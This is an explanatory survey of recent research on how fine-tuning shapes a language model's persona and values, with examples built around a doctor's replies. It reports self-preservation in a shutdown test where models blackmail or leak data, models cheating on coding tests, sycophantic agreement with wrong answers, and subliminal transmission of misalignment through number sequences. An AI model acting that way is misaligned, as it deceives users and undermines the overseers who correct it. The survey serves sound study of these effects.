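Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful in themselves, so a reviewer might catch them before training. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used examples that most reviewers would accept in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions as a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced economist. When asked how to raise taxes, the right-leaning economist warns that taxing capital discourages investment, while the left-leaning one favors taxing capital because the rich own most of it. The answers are dry and academic, never mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

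Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The original GPT-4.1 scored their answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). On average, training on the right-leaning answers moved the scores 0.186 toward the right, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them 0.168 toward the left. Three other judge models, two of them from other companies, produced almost the same pattern.

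The shift extended to some everyday subjects, such as vacation planning, but answers about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious hardly changed. Some answers to leading questions were extreme. One right-leaning model endorsed the pseudoscientific claim that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. A left-leaning model argued that a real redistribution of power usually requires violence or the threat of it.

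The measured effect varies with the test and the model. On OpinionsQA, an outside test, the original model's partisan score was 0.05. It fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In the main experiment, Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model, shifted on average by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so trying to write neutrally doesn't guarantee that the model stays where it was. Ordinary business material can also move it. Just 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant, emphasizing diversity and inclusion, moved the model 0.152 to the left.

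Developers could try to dilute the effect by mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data. When Graham and colleagues tested this, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original model on all ten ideological subjects, while the right-leaning model still differed clearly on only two.

Graham and colleagues also put five training examples into GPT-4.1's prompt without fine-tuning it. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, the prompt usually shifted the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by much less. Fine-tuning may have had a larger effect simply because it used 200 examples and went through them four times.

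### What sort of character would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a general explanation for such results. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs and aims. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular reply to a message, they suggest asking what sort of character would reply that way. Training should make the assistant more like that character.

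Considering who would write the training examples can explain effects of fine-tuning that otherwise look arbitrary. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names would probably be living in the 19th century, when the country had fewer states.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a pretrained model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is a careful character and not a careless one. It then trains on five outputs, each three times as likely to come from the careless character. If we treat the outputs as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives

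$$\frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})} = \frac{1}{99}\times 3^5 = \frac{243}{99} \approx 2.45$$

The probability of the careless character has risen from 1 percent to about 71 percent. It would have been about 21 percent after three outputs and over 98 percent after eight.

The same reasoning explains Betley and colleagues' educational control. A careful programming teacher would write insecure code if a student asked for an example, so the code is no longer evidence against a careful character. Each output then multiplies the odds by about 1 instead of 3. (Researchers have since turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting.)

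The doctor's replies are strong evidence that their writer is a considerate doctor, but they don't change the relative odds of her two possible goals.

Taken literally, the toy calculation would make the careless character practically certain after thousands of insecure programs, but real misaligned models answer many questions normally. One reason may be that the examples are far from independent, so the five-hundredth insecure program adds little evidence beyond the first hundred. A model can also learn the specific habit of writing insecure code without changing its general character.

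### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains. In the strictest version of the account, fine-tuning would only change the probabilities a pretrained model assigns to different characters, as in the toy calculation. They think this version is somewhat too strong, partly because of a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

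In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's next task. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model Claude came from usually gave the two results about equal probability.

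The user is speaking at that point, so a model that only predicted what the user would write would not be expected to favor heads. The assistant's preferences seem to have affected the user's text. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The assistant's traits might carry over into every character the model writes, the model itself might have acquired preferences like the assistant's, or it might have learned to write stories in which things go the way the assistant would like.

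They also describe how a system could pursue an outcome that none of its characters wants. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, instead of having Alice lie. Bob doesn't know what happened, so neither character is lying, but the system still deceives the user.

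If the account is complete, we can study whether a fine-tuned model pursues the doctor's goal by studying only the character the model writes as. If it isn't, we would also have to study how the model chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues didn't find that their account became less useful during 2025, when developers did much more training after pretraining, but they think it could in the future.

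### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, and counted how often each model showed the trained behavior on the training subject and on others.

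The two rates turned out to follow a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here *p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate on the training subject and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the rate on another subject. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 98 percent about 2. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it. The next table uses an invented α of −0.5 to show the slope's effect.

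| Unsafe answers on the training subject | On another subject, if β = 0.6 | On another subject, if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 77% | 55% |

For each pair of subjects, the five models fell close to a single line. In all 14 pairs in the main analysis, the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). For models that had learned unsafe medical advice, the line accounted for 97 percent of the variation in unsafe advice about do-it-yourself projects.

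The line's predictions were less accurate for models not used to fit it, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception on one pair of topics. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Changing the learning rate or training for less time mostly moved a model along the line, so the trait spread less but the model also learned less of the intended behavior. Changing which part of the network to train was more effective. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues tried updating only three consecutive layers. In the medical and do-it-yourself example, the slope was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. Across all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe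 advice, the slope was lower for late layers than for early ones.

Developers can keep more of a trained behavior within the training subject by choosing which layers to update, at least once the model has learned the behavior well. This didn't work for flattery, which appeared on new subjects about as often as on the training subject, whichever layers were updated. Researchers don't yet know why layer depth matters for unsafe advice.

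A company might not want to limit the spread. If the doctor puts comfort first when she prescribes drugs, her model should do the same when a patient asks about surgery or diet. But the company can't use the formula to find out whether her priorities have spread, because Mukherjee and colleagues define a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior, and their rates count answers that fit it. A model could recommend the gentler option on every subject without having the patient's comfort as a goal.

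### Spread from one prompt to another

Developers usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a hidden text such as "You are a helpful assistant." A behavior that a model learns under one system prompt can also appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests.

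They measured how narrowly each behavior had spread:

$$\text{narrowness} = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

*B* is how often or how strongly the model shows the behavior. After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points.

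Zhao and colleagues expected behaviors to spread more widely if the training prompt produced a character close to the model's default persona, the one it adopts without a system prompt. Before training, they estimated how close each character was by comparing the model's internal activity with and without the prompt. Behaviors did tend to spread less widely when the character was further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

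They also directly changed a prompt's distance from the default. They first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to ordinary web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. The narrowness of the cheating was 18.5 points without the first step and −0.1 with it, meaning that after both steps the model cheated about as much under other prompts as under the Playful Mentor one. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it shows that moving a prompt closer to the default can itself make the cheating spread more widely.

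Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and limited how far a behavior spread. They repeated the goblin training but penalized changes to the model's responses when it had no system prompt. The model then mentioned goblins in 61.0 percent of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5 percent under other prompts.

If these findings carry over, training on the doctor's replies under a generic prompt would spread her manner to many other uses of the model, while a more distinctive prompt would confine it. But the strength of the relationship varied between behaviors, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to compare prompts, not to predict exact rates. They tested only fixed system prompts, so the result may not hold when a long conversation sets the model's character.

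### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can pick up a trait from examples that have no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of them. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal in over 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no comparable effect.

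Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. When a teacher model had been trained on insecure code, a student trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students whose teachers had been trained on the two control datasets gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time.

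Subliminal learning, which can pass a liking for owls from one model to another through numbers, requires the two to have a shared or closely matched starting point. It worked reliably between copies of the same model but generally failed between different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI built both from the same initial network. A doctor and a language model have no such shared starting point, so subliminal learning shouldn't pass her priorities to the model through her sign-off.

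The mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. To compare the student's change with the teacher's, we multiply them:

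$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the student also improves at whatever the teacher's change made the teacher better at, unless the product is exactly zero.

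The argument works because the same *J* describes both models. But the doctor's priorities didn't come from a small change to the language model's parameters, so no Δ connects her to the model. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect her replies to transmit traits in this hidden way. The model can learn about her only from patterns in the text that relate to her priorities, such as which drugs she recommends or what she says about them.

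If the company has a language model tidy up the doctor's replies and then fine-tunes another copy of the same model on them, that copy could pick up hidden traits from the model that edited the text, not from the doctor.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may also have contributed to some earlier findings of emergent misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, for example, GPT-4o wrote the bad advice and then trained on it. But subliminal learning can't explain all such findings. Graham and colleagues deliberately used a Claude model to write the examples for GPT-4.1, and Mukherjee and colleagues found unsafe advice spreading in models from several unrelated families.

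Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a grader gave the model's own answers higher scores when they were wrong. The model received only these scores, which carry much less information than thousands of written examples. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

### Did the model infer a goal or pick up a style?

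In these experiments, the model may be inferring what the writer was trying to achieve, or it may be acquiring a broad style of response, such as a tendency to sound reckless, academic or agreeable on any subject.

The best evidence that models infer goals is Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which users asked for the insecure code. The code was the same in both datasets, but only the unrequested code caused wider misalignment. This resembles the infant experiment with the lamp, in which the adult's action stayed the same but her circumstances changed. If the model had learned only the form of the code, both datasets should have had the same effect. But the model could have responded differently to them without inferring a purpose. It could have learned from the control to write insecure code when a user asks for it, which wouldn't affect its answers to other questions.

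Other results are better explained by the model learning a broad style. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. Afterwards, the model was less likely to correct people with dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed intrusive thoughts on a nearby 5G tower, the fine-tuned model sympathized, while the original model firmly corrected the mistake. The training answers were accurate, so their tone seems to have caused the change.

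In the economics experiments, too, rewriting the academic answers in a typical assistant's tone weakened the shift, although the content was the same. Some of the effect may come from word associations, because the training also changed answers to questions about physical directions, which have nothing to do with economic views. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47 percent of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose them 54 to 55 percent of the time, and those trained on left-leaning economics did so 39 to 42 percent of the time.

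The right-leaning model also gave more extreme answers than the original to questions designed to draw out hard-left views (0.31 compared with 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1). This is hard to explain if it had only adopted right-wing aims, so it may partly have learned to state strong opinions.

The two readings can overlap, because tone is evidence about a person. Someone who writes like a wellness magazine is probably more open to alternative medicine than someone who writes like a textbook. A model could therefore pick up beliefs and aims from style alone, which might not be the writer's own. If people who write warmly are usually agreeable, training on the doctor's greetings and reassurance might make the model too ready to agree with patients, even if she often tells them they are mistaken.

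We could distinguish a learned goal from a learned tone or set of opinions by testing the model where its usual recommendations no longer serve that goal. Suppose we ask the right-leaning economics model to advise a city where deregulation has made housing more expensive. If it learned to aim for cheap housing, it should recommend something else, but if it learned to favor deregulation, it will probably recommend more of it. The ideological and misalignment scores in these studies measure only the kind of answer a model gives, so we can't use them to tell which it learned.

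Most of the personas are also synthetic. Language models wrote nearly all of Graham and colleagues' examples and the bad advice that Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and every example in a set shows the same trait. Real people are less consistent, and their mistakes are usually honest.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data, including real vulnerable code and incorrect math solutions. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but mainly when their writing was becoming garbled too. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the models trained on human data. A careful person can also get a math problem wrong, so in the toy calculation each error would shift the odds much less than deliberately bad advice does. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious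 human writing could cause emergent misalignment.

Even if human text does shift a model's character, the model may fill in traits the text doesn't show with typical ones. For example, many economists who want higher taxes on capital also hold left-wing views on criminal justice, but some favor harsh sentences. A model fine-tuned on the tax writings of an economist who favors harsh sentences would probably become more lenient about crime, because it would have inferred a coherent character that doesn't match the economist's.

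## When the same demonstrations teach different values

A fine-tuned model fills in what its training examples leave open, so the same examples could give two models different values. Researchers have done this deliberately by changing what a model learns before it trains on the examples, or by changing the reasons and requests paired with them.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The problem is older than fine-tuned chatbots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still played skillfully but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

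The agents received the correct reward throughout training. But in every level, moving right earned as much as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, where behavior alone is not enough to identify the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

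A little variety in training mostly fixed the problem. Agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to go after coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the training levels favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with many more existing tendencies than this agent had, and developers can add others.

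### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Some AI developers write a model spec, or constitution, which describes how their model should behave. They then fine-tune the model on examples of that behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

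In one toy experiment, the fine-tuning examples were chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or American things, or they might just like cream cheese.

The researchers wrote one spec for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items when asked about subjects such as art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

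The researchers also trained control copies on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese chats. These copies showed the intended value less than copies trained on both the documents and the chats. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

They then tried the method on a more serious problem, using a test in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were simple one-reply conversations, very different from the test.

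Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With enough fine-tuning examples, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

### How well the method holds up

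Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reran both experiments in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. For the email test, they evaluated the models Li and colleagues had released and found harmful action rates of 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3, similar to the original results.

They repeated the cheese experiment on six models, rebuilding some of the materials that were not public. Documents praising affordable cheese might make a model favor affordable things even without the chats, so they calculated whether the combination did more than its parts:

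$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{chats}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

*T* is how often a model favors the value. Suppose it does so 50 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 60 percent with only the documents and 55 percent with only the chats. If the two effects add up, the model with both reaches 65 percent and *I* is zero. A positive *I* means the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

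| Model | *I* for affordability | *I* for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, Gemma's result for America is barely positive, and the other five can't be distinguished from zero. Each result comes from a single training run. So documents can change which value a model learns from the same examples, but the effect is inconsistent in small models. Some of what the models seem to learn from the cheese chats also comes from the documents alone.

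Baines and colleagues set their main experiment in an invented world, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. In this world, a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Under one motive, called Coin, the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew. Under the other, the dispatcher follows a Charter, which rules out unqualified crews and then favors those with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers trained copies of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same crew.

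When the motives later conflicted, the Charter copy followed the Charter 90 percent of the time, and the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This strongly supports Li and colleagues' basic claim.

But the effect was easy to undo. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that fit only the opposite motive. The Charter copy then followed the Charter 13 percent of the time, and the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. In conversation, the altered Charter copy still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as much as before, even though it mostly acted on price.

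This is a weakness for a developer who wants the documents to prevail, but it is partly a strength for someone modeling a real person, because only the conflicting assignments are evidence of which motive is right. If the doctor's records included even a few dozen cases in which she had to choose between low cost and comfort, we would want those cases to outweigh an essay about her priorities.

The documents were also a poor substitute for fine-tuning examples. The Charter has seven rules, and in another experiment the examples demonstrated only five. Documents covering all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with general descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models followed the rules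 that the fine-tuning examples left out less as fine-tuning went on.

The type of later training matters too. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI behaves well, and another on scenarios in which it behaves badly. The copies differed on questions similar to the scenarios. After training on math, coding and similar reasoning tasks, they showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or in tests where they acted as agents.

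That experiment used a different kind of document and had no fine-tuning examples for the documents to explain. It doesn't contradict the cheese result, but it suggests that a value learned from stories can have little influence on a model's behavior after a lot of other training.

### Good answers with and without reasons

A developer can also put the reasons in the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the new training, the model did such things in 22 percent of test cases.

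The researchers first fine-tuned the assistant on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In each example, the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. This only reduced the rate of misbehavior to 15 percent. They then gave a model extra instructions about ethics, had it write new answers, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

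In another dataset, which resembled the tests much less, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant explains what it would recommend and why. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on much larger datasets of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behavior.

Claude had drafted each piece of advice and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Training on the unrevised drafts left the rate at 19 percent. So training on advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself, and the content of the answers mattered a great deal.

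Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they show good reasoning as well as good actions. Their results fit this, but the extra instructions and the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. A cleaner test would train two models on examples with identical actions and equally careful prose, but one model's examples would omit the reasons or replace them with irrelevant ones.

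Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effect OpenAI looked for. This may be because Anthropic's later training was aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's was aimed at reasoning.

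After training on the documents, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". This resembles the difference between representing a goal and pursuing it. A model of the doctor could likewise describe her priorities correctly but base its advice on different ones.

### Changing the request instead of the reply

The same outputs can teach a model different things if the prompts change. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and capitals. But when they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals.

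Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Fine-tuning raises a recorded token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which the instruction lowers from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

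In one test of this explanation, the researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

Inoculation can also limit the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but when tested without the instruction, it almost never gave malicious answers to other questions.

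A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), includes an example much like the doctor's. A user proposes an answer to a math problem, and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the solution. In training the user is always right, so the replies fit both an assistant that agrees because the answer is correct and one that agrees with anything. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model tended to agree with wrong answers too. It did so less when the training requests had stated that the user's answer was correct.

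The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Inoculation can also hide a trait instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could still give malicious answers when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result when the training prompts used an invented word to mark the bad behavior.

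Dubiński and colleagues also returned to Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which users request the insecure code. After this training, GPT-4.1 seemed unharmed in the usual tests, but it gave a significant number of malicious answers when the questions contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was educational. The stated purpose limited where the bad character appeared but did not fully prevent the model from learning it. This weakens the case that the model had simply understood that the code served a harmless goal.

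The training data for the doctor's model should include the circumstances behind her recommendations. If she recommended the cheaper drug for three months because the other was out of stock, the training messages should mention the shortage. The model is then less likely to learn a general preference for cheap drugs, though it might still learn to prefer them whenever someone mentions a shortage.

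### Predicting which other values will move

Training a model to put comfort first might also make it less frank or less respectful of patients' wishes. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects before training.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four models on one value at a time. They then tested each copy in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If *a* is how well the original model's actions fit a value and *a*′ is how well the trained copy's do, the effect is

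$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If training for honesty raises a model's kindness score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, and *G* is 0.5. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, *G* is −0.5.

To predict *G*, the researchers ran the original model on replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. They expected training on one value to help another if the differences for the two values pointed in similar directions. The best of these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05.

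The internal measure treats the effect of honesty on kindness as the same as the effect of kindness on honesty, and any method that does this can reach only about 0.89. At 0.45, the measure could help a company decide which side effects to test for, but it couldn't replace the tests. The weak result for descriptions also suggests that the names of a person's values are a poor guide to which ones will change together in a model.

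Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then put a reply that violated those values into the conversation. Models whose six values were more similar internally, by the same measure, were more likely to return to them (a rank correlation of 0.43). A person whose priorities conflict may therefore be harder to model reliably, even if her records show all of them clearly.

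### What finished replies leave out

The doctor's notes, drafts and complaints to colleagues might contain more about what she is trying to do than her finished replies to patients.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions written from one belief, such as the belief that one is incapable or the belief that one is lovable. The reactions rarely named the belief.

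The researchers then used a questionnaire to test what the reactions had not covered, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain an event. The models chose answers that fit the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the belief of being incapable also said "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The models had learned something that affected their actions well outside the examples, although a belief about oneself is not the same as a goal.

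The same sentences had less effect in other formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. If this carries over to goals, training the doctor's model to write her notes should affect it more than training it on a biography that quotes them.

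Wu and colleagues gave each model a single belief, but when 515 adults took a short form of the questionnaire, those who chose negative answers mostly mixed different negative beliefs. A model trained on reactions from more than one belief learned the main belief less distinctly.

Researchers have begun to collect people's own reasons as well. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes a dataset in which people talking to an AI model also recorded their thoughts. Leading models had trouble guessing these thoughts, which contained information missing from the messages. Including the thoughts improved predictions of what the users would do.

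*MIMESIS* (2026) uses such reports to train models that play the part of a user. The model writes the user's private reasoning first and then the message. Training the reasoning requires the reports because messages alone don't include it. *HumanLM* (2026) instead trains on attitudes inferred from the messages. A model that copies the wording of "bad idea" may learn to use the word "bad" but fail to reproduce the person's next disagreement, which might be sarcastic.

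In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), fine-tuning on online shoppers' actions, together with reasons a language model had inferred for them, made a model better at predicting the next action, though it was right only 17.26 percent of the time. The inferred reasons may have helped it predict, but they can't add anything the shoppers knew that the records didn't show.

Drafts could be more informative than explanations, because they can show a choice changing. Suppose the doctor recommends the cheaper drug, looks up its side effects and then crosses it out in favor of a more expensive one. The draft shows that the doctor chose comfort over cost when the two conflicted, while the finished reply might show only an ordinary recommendation.

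### If the stated reasons are rationalizations

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterward. If that is true of the doctor, training the model on the reasons she gives could teach it a goal she never had.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on everyday choices. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed in nine ways, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices.

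For the average person, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people who saw all of someone's choices judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did. So people seem to have some direct knowledge of their reasons, beyond what they could infer from their own choices.

This is more encouraging than Nisbett and Wilson would predict, but the conditions favored accurate reports. Participants described their choices soon after making them, could see a list of possible reasons, and had little cause to flatter themselves. They were also less accurate about how they had combined the features than about which ones mattered. A doctor explaining years of prescriptions has had more time to forget and has more reason to prefer an explanation that sounds caring.

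A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Take again the odds of 70 to 30 that a doctor puts comfort first rather than low cost. She tells us that she puts comfort first. A doctor who really does so would say this 90 percent of the time, and *q* is the chance that a doctor who puts cost first would say it too:

$$P(\text{comfort} \mid \text{she says comfort}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3\,q}$$

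If doctors who care most about cost usually admit it, and *q* is 0.1, the probability rises to about 95 percent. If they usually claim to care most about comfort, and *q* is 0.6, it rises only to about 78 percent. Finding the same explanation in a thousand letters adds little evidence, because a doctor who has settled on an explanation will keep using it.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make this allowance. In the cheese experiment, the researchers made up both explanations for the preferences, yet each could influence what a model learned. A model could adopt the doctor's rationalization just as readily, especially if nothing in her records conflicts with it.

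A model may also learn her reasons without acting on them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement in its reasoning, then gave a response that didn't reflect them.

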